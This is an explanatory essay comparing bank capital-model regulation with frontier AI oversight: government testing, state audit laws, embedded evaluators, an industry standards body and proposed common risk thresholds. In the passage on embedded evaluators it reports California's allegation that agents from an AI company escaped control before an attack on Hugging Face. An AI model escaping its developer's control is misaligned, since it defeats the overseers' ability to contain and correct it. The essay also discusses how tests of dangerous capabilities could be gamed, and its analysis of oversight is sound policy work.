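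Even if Lall is right about who shaped Basel II, the timing objection still stands, because a rule can't cause reckless lending before it takes effect. Banks may have changed their behaviour in anticipation, but that needs separate evidence. The loan models more plausibly made the crisis worse once it had begun. Banks that had just reduced their capital had less left to absorb losses. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, estimated default probabilities in Germany rose, capital requirements rose with them, and banks that used models cut lending more than others did.

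### Test portfolios and tighter limits on models

After the crisis, the Basel Committee compared banks' loan models much as it compared their trading models, by having 32 large banks assess the same borrowers. Its *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) found that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. The Committee estimated that these differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

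This kind of test finds outliers without waiting for borrowers to default. It can't show which bank is right, and it would miss an error that all the banks shared, like the German banks' general optimism about safe-looking companies. A bank might also take more care over a supervisor's test than over its everyday lending.

Supervisors also inspected models more closely. The European Central Bank, which now supervises many of the banks in the German study, began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

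In the same year, the Basel Committee restricted banks' use of their own models in cases where defaults are rare or data are poor. Banks may no longer estimate the loss given default on loans to other banks or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, and they may not use internal models for shareholdings. The Committee also set minimum values for the estimates banks can still make. For company loans, the estimated probability of default can't go below 0.05%. That minimum may be too low. The safest-looking quarter of the German loans had an average estimate of 0.06%, already above the minimum, but the actual default rate was nearly nine times higher.

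### The output floor

The Committee's most important new limit was the output floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Banks calculate the risk-weighted assets for each loan by multiplying its capital requirement by 12.5, the inverse of the basic 8% minimum.

Suppose the standard approach gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. Without a floor, it needs capital of 8% of €60 billion, or €4.8 billion. With the floor, it must use €72.5 billion, so it needs €5.8 billion. If even more optimistic models gave €50 billion, the bank would still need €5.8 billion.

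The floor has no effect on a bank whose models give €80 billion, and that bank could still save capital by lowering its estimates until the total reached €72.5 billion. If the €100 million loan were a bank's only loan, the floor would be 72.5% of €8 million, or €5.8 million, and reducing the default estimate from 1% to 0.5% would still save the bank €1.59 million, compared with €1.82 million without the floor. Since the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank can also use a very low estimate for one portfolio without reaching the floor if its estimates for other portfolios are high.

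In 2026 the floor's status differs between the EU, the UK and the US.

| Jurisdiction | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025, at 55% this year, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| UK | Not yet in force; scheduled to start in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 |
| US | No 72.5% floor; the largest banks must meet the stricter of two calculations, which regulators propose to replace |

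At the EU's current 55%, the bank in the example would have a floor of €55 billion, below the €60 billion from its models, so the floor would not yet affect it. The EU also softened the standard calculation for companies without an external credit rating. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor can count only 65% of a loan to such a company, instead of 100%, if the bank itself estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less.

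This makes the limit on a bank's estimates depend partly on those estimates. For the €100 million loan, an estimate of 0.5% would reduce the standard requirement from €8 million to €5.2 million, and the floor would be 72.5% of that, or €3.77 million. That is less than the €5.57 million from the bank's model, so the floor would have no effect. The EU allows the exception because few European companies have external ratings and many unrated ones are sound. But it weakens the floor for borrowers that banks rate as safe, the group for which the German banks made their largest errors.

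The US already has a stricter rule in one respect. Its largest banks calculate their capital requirement under both the standard approach and their own models and must meet the higher figure, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. A bank therefore can't use its models to reduce its requirement below the standard one at all.

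In March 2026 American regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with one. The change would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* says these banks could no longer use internal models for loans but could still use them for trading, where no output floor would apply.

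The reform that would take away banks' models is also expected to lower their capital requirements. Holland & Knight reports that the main requirement for the largest banks would fall by up to about 4.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects a modest overall decrease that would still leave capital well above its level before the crisis. Regulators can stop banks from measuring their own risk and loosen the standard in the same reform, so the two choices need separate scrutiny.

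Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal had no deadline for banks to comply. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### The case against standard formulas

Banks reasonably object that a standard formula is blunt. The standard approach requires €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan whether the borrower's default probability is 0.1% or 5%. The Basel II formula requires about €2.4 million in the first case and about €12 million in the second. The standard approach therefore requires too much capital for the safe loan and too little for the risky one, which also pays more interest. This gives banks an incentive to lend more to the risky company, which is the problem Basel II was meant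 to solve.

Banks can exploit a fixed formula without misreporting anything. The economist Viral Acharya, whose work Behn and colleagues cite, argues that regulators set the risk weights on mortgage-backed securities so low that banks bought enough of them to endanger the whole system. Every bank had a reason to make the same mistake, whereas internal models leave at least some chance that banks will make different ones.

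Supervisors could instead write detailed models themselves. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would learn how the official model worked and look for borrowers whose risk it underestimated. They prefer simpler rules that give banks less discretion, and their 2025 review favours measures such as the leverage ratio. This ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are, so a bank can't reduce the requirement by changing a risk estimate. But the bank would need as much capital for a safe government bond as for a loan of the same size to a failing company, so a leverage ratio works better as a backstop than as the only rule.

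## Government testers, outside auditors and an industry standards body

Bank supervisors could inspect a bank's model without the bank's consent, but outsiders who want to check a frontier AI model in the US or the UK mostly need the developer's consent. Some are government scientists, and others are auditors the developer hires. The auditors would mostly check whether the developer follows its own framework, and few would ask whether the framework is strict enough.

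### Government institutes

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hatheway (2026) explains in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI works through "voluntary agreements" with developers. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI therefore sees only what each company agrees to show it, and a company could presumably withdraw. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, is in much the same position because British law gives it no power to demand a model.

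Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs a developer's fees. But CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and Hatheway doubts it is independent of industry influence, however rigorous its tests may be.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the February dispute over the company's framework, had not shown it could work alone for long periods. But CAISI saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Both findings could be right, since a model can keep making progress for days and still be unable to finish a project. CAISI's result was relevant to whether OpenAI needed more safeguards, but OpenAI decided how to interpret it.

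In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan how the government could vet new models before release. The review would not necessarily have blocked a release. On 3 June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and the next day OpenAI proposed making federal evaluations of the most capable models mandatory before public release, without letting regulators decide whether a company can deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Under that proposal, a company could still release a model after a bad result.

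The government has other ways to stop a release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a de facto market ban. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further, claiming that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. If so, a developer might face no consequences after a bad test, or might face a ban without knowing which standard it had failed to meet.

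### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to make large AI developers hire outside auditors, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law closely follows California's SB 53 and lets developers define their own thresholds. From 1 January 2028, it also requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year.

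The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make any payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The law doesn't require a developer to change auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish by law. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" includes the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to repeat an evaluation would have to argue that access to the model was necessary.

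The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. No clause requires the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are low enough. The auditor can recommend improvements, but only to how the developer ensures compliance.

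This kind of audit can still catch serious problems. Birch, the developer in the earlier example, promised to restrict any model that completes 16 of 20 simulated attacks. Suppose it reports a score of 13, but the auditor reads the logs and finds that the model completed 17 and that staff threw out four successes, citing software faults. If Birch's framework doesn't allow this, the auditor would have found a breach that nobody else outside the company could have seen. But if the model did complete only 13, Birch would pass the audit even if 13 successful attacks were enough to make the model dangerous.

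California's abandoned audit clause from July 2025 would have required the auditor to identify passages too unclear to check. Illinois doesn't require this, though an auditor could mention such passages when explaining a deviation.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The law lets the developer keep its redactions even if these officials ask for more. A bad report carries no penalty of its own, but the Attorney General can use it as evidence that the developer broke its framework. Skipping the audit is also a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

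Illinois lawmakers adopted amendments that clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, the Daily Herald reports. The amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, which the law covers, and from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the emergency management agency. Lawmakers also postponed the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028.

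### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

California adopted two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires any developer to hire one.

The first, AB 1405, requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors can sell or conduct a "covered" audit, meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI developer needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the developer followed its own safety protocols, where these are within the audit's scope, and list anything the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in access. These disclosures should make it harder for a developer to severely restrict an audit and then present the result as showing no problems.

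The auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The law also protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct by the auditor, but it doesn't give them the same protection if they report that the developer's model is dangerous.

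Auditors can't check their own work, and nobody can audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving a job there that materially involved the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or negotiating for one during the audit. An auditor could therefore start discussing a job with the developer the day after finishing, and that prospect might influence the report.

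The second law is SB 813, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028 the same agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and choosing the metrics for doing so. This comes closer to judging adequacy, because an auditor assessing a model's risks directly could conclude that they are too high even if the developer had followed its framework. But no developer has to hire such an auditor, and the law sets no maximum level of risk for a model. State senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

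| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a check compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The developer, from a state register | The developer, from organisations the state has designated |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | What the developer provides, with gaps reported | What the developer agrees to |
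| Standard | The law and the developer's framework | State law and the developer's protocols | The checker's own metrics and methods |
| After a bad finding | The developer publishes it, and the Attorney General can sue over a breach | No automatic consequence | No automatic consequence |

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to get checked. At first, a certificate from a state-approved body would have given a model's developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This makes a lenient certificate less useful to a careless developer, but it also gives a careful developer less reason to pay for a thorough audit.

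Lawmakers also dropped an "advanced safety standard". A state agency would have published it to identify systems that substantially exceeded the minimum legal requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a covered audit too. It had included whether a model met minimum safety requirements in state law, and it now includes only the controls a company has in place to comply.

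### The White House commitment

In September 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to the Cato Institute, each company promised to:

- implement "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour
- give an internal team the power to make sure this happens
- have an external auditor evaluate both
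- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

Each company chooses its own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. Cato considers this an advantage, because licensing can be slow and prescriptive, while a flexible commitment can change as quickly as the technology does. It also argues that the audits would have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that publicly promises robust controls and doesn't introduce them. After an accident, the auditor's records could help a court decide whether the company was negligent or whether nobody in the industry had foreseen the problem.

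Cato expects the auditor to examine whether a company's processes for reducing risk are sound, although the Illinois law doesn't require this check on adequacy. Cato also asks which agency or document would define "robust". If none does, the auditor has to decide, and the company can choose an auditor whose definition suits it.

The same vagueness weakens enforcement by the FTC, because a company that promises "robust" controls can defend almost any controls it has. The breach would be plain if the company had promised to run a named test before every release and then skipped it. The Illinois law is less flexible but easier to enforce in this respect, because it specifies which documents the company must produce and lets the Attorney General seek a penalty.

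Cato itself raises three other problems. A new company that doesn't sign the commitment isn't bound by it, although courts might eventually treat it as an industry standard. Smaller companies didn't help write the rules, which may later apply to them. The commitment also puts no clear limits on the government, so a company doesn't know whether a good audit will protect it from legal action or whether a bad one could lead to a ban. These problems are good reasons for a law, although Cato prefers a light approach.

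### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what happened months ago. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside teams work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally, and OpenAI said it would match the promise.

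These embedded evaluators could notice problems early enough to act on them. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. An outsider who could read the monitoring logs and staff messages might have asked about those signs.

However, an evaluator checking "adherence" to a company's commitments is checking compliance, and might think a threshold was far too high but have no formal role in saying so. People who work beside a company's staff for months may also start to see risks as the staff do. Critics of bank supervision worried about this softer kind of capture too.

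The developer also decides which outside evaluators to invite. Hatheway notes that METR, one of the best-known, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. This arrangement has not prevented criticism, since METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But a laboratory that disliked a report could offer less access or computing power next time.

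A law could prevent companies from ending outside evaluation when it becomes inconvenient. Rubio-Licht reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, and that OpenAI supports it.

Evaluators need more than guaranteed access. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. They also need measurement standards, a way to tell the right people outside the company when a model fails a check, and someone with the power to make the company fix the problem. Bogen warned that without these, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

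### A FINRA for AI

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded mostly by its members' fees. Its authority comes from federal law, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. FINRA can demand its members' records and fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

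| | FINRA | An AI body created only by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The law, by making firms join | The companies that set it up |
| Who pays | Member firms | Probably the same companies |
| Access | A power to demand records and testimony | What members agree to give |
| Standard | FINRA's rules and federal securities law | Tests that members agree on |
| After a bad finding | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Whatever members have agreed to accept |

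An AI standards body would need legal backing to do what FINRA does. A broker that FINRA expels can't keep trading with the public, but an AI company that left a voluntary body after a bad result could still release its model, at the risk of losing customers or being sued.

FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm can easily control it. An AI body would start with a few companies that supplied most of its money, models and experts. One of them could threaten to leave, which would take away much of the body's budget and perhaps a third of the models it was meant to test.

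SEC supervision would help but would not guarantee strictness. The SEC supervised Bear Stearns directly before 2008, and its staff knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but did not act on them. An AI standards body would need a government supervisor with the technical knowledge to recognise a lenient test and the independence to reject it.

Elon Musk has proposed a different version, in which AI companies, including leading Chinese ones, would test each other's models before release. A rival has more reason than a paid auditor to look hard for faults, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and it would learn a lot about its competitor's unreleased model. Companies might also go easy on each other, since their own models would later be tested the same way.

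### A federal minimum standard

MLex (2026) reported that federal legislation had stalled by 10 September, even as the largest AI companies and California's governor urged Congress to set national standards. The main proposals differ on whether the government should test models, require outsiders to test them, or also decide how safe a model must be, and ARI wants the government to do all three.

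Under its plan, developers would still write their own frameworks, including thresholds that describe a model's behaviour or evaluation results. But each framework would have to meet a federal minimum for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. The regulator would update the minimum on a fixed schedule, using advice from companies, government scientists and independent researchers. It could change the technical requirements but could never reduce the public's safety margin.

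ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its framework ("compliance assurance") from checking whether the framework meets the federal minimum ("adequacy assurance"). Other proposals tend to combine the two. Under ARI's proposal, private auditors could eventually help with compliance assurance, but only the government could judge adequacy.

Birch would pass the first check, because it restricts models that complete 16 of 20 attacks, as it promised. If the federal minimum required restrictions at 10, Birch would fail the second check and have to lower its threshold. Alder, the competitor that set its threshold at 10 and then broke its promise, would fail the first check, but its framework would pass the second.

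ARI doesn't think enough capable private auditors exist yet, so its plan would introduce them gradually for each kind of risk:

1. At first, only government examiners would check developers.
2. Later, each developer would also choose a government-accredited auditor.
3. Eventually, the developer would choose one accredited auditor and the government would assign a second.

If two examiners reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate. A developer could still choose a lenient auditor, but it couldn't choose the other examiner, whose different findings would draw attention to the leniency. The government would keep conducting some examinations itself at every stage so that it could still check auditors' work.

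Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and a cap would limit the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from any one developer. The cap would be hard to set because the plan covers only a handful of developers, and a 20% cap would mean that an auditor with no other income needed at least five of them as clients. ARI would therefore adjust the cap to the size of the market.

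If someone found a danger the standards had missed, senior officials could order a developer to stop work on a model, add safeguards or recall it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This process would protect developers better than export controls or unexplained delays do, and it would let the government act sooner than it could through a lawsuit like California's.

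The plan's obvious weakness is that it needs many skilled examiners. The SEC had about 25 people to supervise five investment banks, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to hire. ARI proposes special hiring and pay rules, like those of US national laboratories, and expects the volume of work to be a bigger problem than a lack of competence. That volume could grow quickly. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will pass 10^26 training operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. ARI would cover only developers that also spend at least $100 million a year on training, and would have the regulator update the computing threshold regularly.

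The promise never to reduce the safety margin could also make a bad test hard to replace. If the regulator used one to set a minimum, it might have to prove that a better test was at least as protective before it could switch. ARI would let Congress reconsider everything after nine years, which is a long time to keep using a bad test in this field. The promise would, however, stop companies from weakening their frameworks below a level already set, which SB 53 allows if they publish the change and a justification.

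Illinois has already provided for developers to meet its requirements by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires substantially equivalent incident reports and independent audits. ARI would similarly let federal compliance satisfy state requirements that are no stricter, and leave states free to demand more. A federal law that overrode the states without requiring audits would leave developers with less outside scrutiny than Illinois has planned.

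### Who writes the tests

Most of these arrangements let AI companies help design the checks. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. An industry body would presumably rely even more on its members' engineers.

In an opinion piece about the White House working group, Hatheway objects that a review designed with the companies under review isn't independent. Her argument applies more widely. A company can influence a test without cheating, for instance by arguing for tasks its models do poorly on, or for a pass mark just above its latest model's score. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding, that publish their methods and results.

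She acknowledges that this is difficult because most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A test written without the companies' researchers might fail to reveal a model's dangerous capabilities, and the model would then pass.

Including engineers from several competitors helps guard against tests that favor one company. If OpenAI proposed a test that happened to suit its own models, Google's engineers would have a reason to object. But none of the engineers would have the same reason to object to a test that was too easy for every company's model, so the safety experts or the state would have to object instead.

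Companies could also advise on how to run a test without deciding what result is acceptable. As ARI puts it, "input is different from authorship". Similarly, in 1996 bank supervisors let banks estimate their own correlations but kept control of the capital multiplier. Hatheway draws a comparison with medicines, where drug companies conduct the clinical trials but the Food and Drug Administration sets the framework for them.

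## Can common thresholds be set from outside?

A federal minimum of the kind ARI proposes would need a level for each risk and an agreed way to measure it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to supply both in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They propose minimum thresholds for cyberattacks and automated AI research, but found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

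Their plan sets a minimum threshold for every company and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. A company could set a stricter threshold but not a looser one. If the minimum were 10 of 20 simulated attacks, Birch, the developer in the earlier example, could no longer set its threshold at 16. A common minimum should also help careful companies, which now face pressure to match competitors whose thresholds are weaker or harder to check.

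Two models from April 2026 illustrate the problem. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no requirements under it, although Anthropic voluntarily delayed the model.

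### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm, the average damage per year once the chance of success is taken into account. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The harm that AI adds is the result with AI minus the result without it. This added harm is then multiplied by a release factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through an online service, higher if anyone can download the weights, and lower if the company restricts access.

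One of their ten kinds of attack is taking over a large company's network, often to demand a ransom. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. They assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000. They take the success rate of 60% from the 6 completed attacks in 10:

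5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

This counts only the extra attempts, so there is no baseline to subtract. But it assumes that AI doesn't help with the original 50,000 attempts. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be (55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million) − (50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million) = $32 billion.

A lower success rate changes the result just as drastically. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, and get 8.4%. The added harm is then 5,000 × 0.084 × $4 million = $1.68 billion, about a seventh of the first figure. They call the gap an open question and leave the lower rate out of their totals. The lower rate also seems hard to reconcile with their baseline, in which attackers without AI succeed half the time.

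| Who can use the model | Release factor | Added harm at 60% success | Added harm at 8.4% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $24 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | 1 | $12 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million | $15 million |

If a regulator allowed $1 billion of added harm from this kind of attack, the choice between the two success rates would determine whether a company could release the model with filters.

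Anterola and colleagues call all their values "author-calibrated priors for illustration". They did not base the release factors on measurements, and they chose baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack that add up to $500 billion. That total is an outside estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime damage, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Across all ten kinds, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. The comparison figure of $1 billion is borrowed from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas about 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from small, high-volume crimes such as phishing and common malware. By the same method, a model that never completed the network attack would still add about $49.9 billion, roughly fifty times the comparison figure. The calculation therefore can't identify the point at which models become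 dangerous, because much weaker models already far exceed $1 billion.

It also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### A test instead of a dollar limit

Anterola and colleagues base their minimum threshold on whether a model can complete the 32-step attack at all, not on these dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model did so with fixed software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The budget matters because models keep doing better with more tokens, so one that fails at 100 million might succeed at a billion. They prefer "at all" to a set success rate because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and a figure such as 5% would be harder to defend.

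To keep the outcome from depending on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 44.5%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the safeguards. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would fix this, since a model would then need at least two successes in ten.

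Ten attempts are also too few to clear a model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten (0.95^10), but only an 8% chance of failing fifty in a row.

The proposed minimum is fairly lenient. GPT-5.3-Codex failed all ten attempts, so the minimum would not have required the safeguards OpenAI applied as a precaution in February. A minimum is meant to allow developers to be more cautious than it requires. The bigger gap is at the highest level. Only OpenAI has a Critical level for cyber, and Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold there is not yet possible. They suggest higher steps, such as finding and exploiting real software flaws, but do not give pass marks for them. OpenAI has already placed Astra at Critical, so the part of the proposal that is ready to use covers a stage that leading models have passed.

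### Why biology has no number

The same formula doesn't work for biological weapons. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so its three terms (the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of casualties) are all guesses. Without anything like the breach reports that researchers can use to correct cyber estimates, a bad biological estimate could go unnoticed for decades.

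Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Models already score near the maximum on some written tests of planning, but there is no agreed test of how much AI helps with the later, practical stages.

Anthropic has run trials comparing people working with and without its models. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip may both be due to chance, and outsiders can't repeat the trials.

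Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if the model doubled an attacker's overall chance of success and the improvement came from the practical stages. They reason that good planning advice is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work.

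This condition is harder to justify than it looks. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else, for an overall chance of 1 in 2,000. Perfect help with planning would raise this to 1 in 1,000. The risk would still be small, but it would have doubled, and the proposed threshold would not capture the increase. The practical barriers may also weaken as laboratories automate more of their work.

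### Five times the usual pace

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a threshold that the three leading companies have, in effect, already accepted, rather than estimating harm, since nothing comparable has happened before. Anthropic's doubled pace, kept up for a year, produces one extra year of progress. OpenAI's fivefold pace produces the same amount in three months, because (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1. Google's wording includes no number, so it is consistent with both. They choose OpenAI's version as the common minimum because reaching it takes a more capable model.

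The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can be used to measure progress. On Anthropic's version of the index, Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 after 134 days, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the pace between two earlier Claude models, which was 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the earlier pace.

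An outsider could repeat this calculation, which is an improvement on a threshold that only the company can interpret. But the companies still set the level, because the least demanding of their thresholds becomes the minimum for all. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold of double the usual pace, but that announcement would have no consequences under the common threshold.

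The two thresholds are also equivalent only over the periods chosen for the comparison. A company that worked at three times the usual pace for two years would gain four extra years of progress without ever reaching five times the usual pace. A limit on total extra progress would apply to this case.

Companies could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 134 days, its apparent pace would have halved. A higher score also doesn't distinguish between a speed-up caused by AI and one caused by the company buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues answer that very fast progress may justify extra safeguards whatever the cause, because it makes every other risk grow faster.

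### What an auditor would need

| Risk | What an auditor could do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Repeat the network attack with the same budget, software and number of attempts | Measurements of how often criminals pass customer checks, get round filters and monitoring, or steal accounts or weights |
| Biological weapons | Review the company's tests and trials | Trials that outsiders can repeat, and expert estimates for each stage |
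| Automated AI research | Recalculate the pace from benchmark scores and release dates | The date each model became available inside the company, and records of staff and computing power |

The cyber measurements matter most when a company relies on restricted access. To bring $67.9 billion of added harm below $1 billion, the restrictions would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release (1 ÷ 67.9). An auditor could test that percentage instead of accepting a label such as "trusted access". The limit is uncertain because it depends on the estimate of global cybercrime. It would be 7.4% if that estimate were $100 billion and 0.7% if it were $1 trillion.

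Much of this evidence is inside the companies. Anterola and colleagues conclude that an outsider could partly verify their cyber threshold now, but that enforcing it would require a body with the power to demand audits.

### Where aviation and nuclear power get their numbers

American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator can't check this by counting crashes, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to fly a billion hours.

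Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, which they learn from tests and years of service. If an aircraft has three control systems that fail independently, each once in 1,000 flight-hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. But if a shared fault disables all three once in a million hours, the risk is about a thousand times the limit. Engineers therefore need records that show why parts failed as well as how often.

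Nuclear safety works in a similar way. Serious accidents are rare, but pumps, valves and backup generators fail often enough for engineers to measure. Koessler and colleagues explain that when a risk falls between the levels Britain treats as unacceptable and broadly acceptable, the operator has to keep reducing it unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this test vague and think it discourages innovation. But it lets a regulator avoid relying entirely on one exact number, which could suit AI, where the estimates are much rougher.

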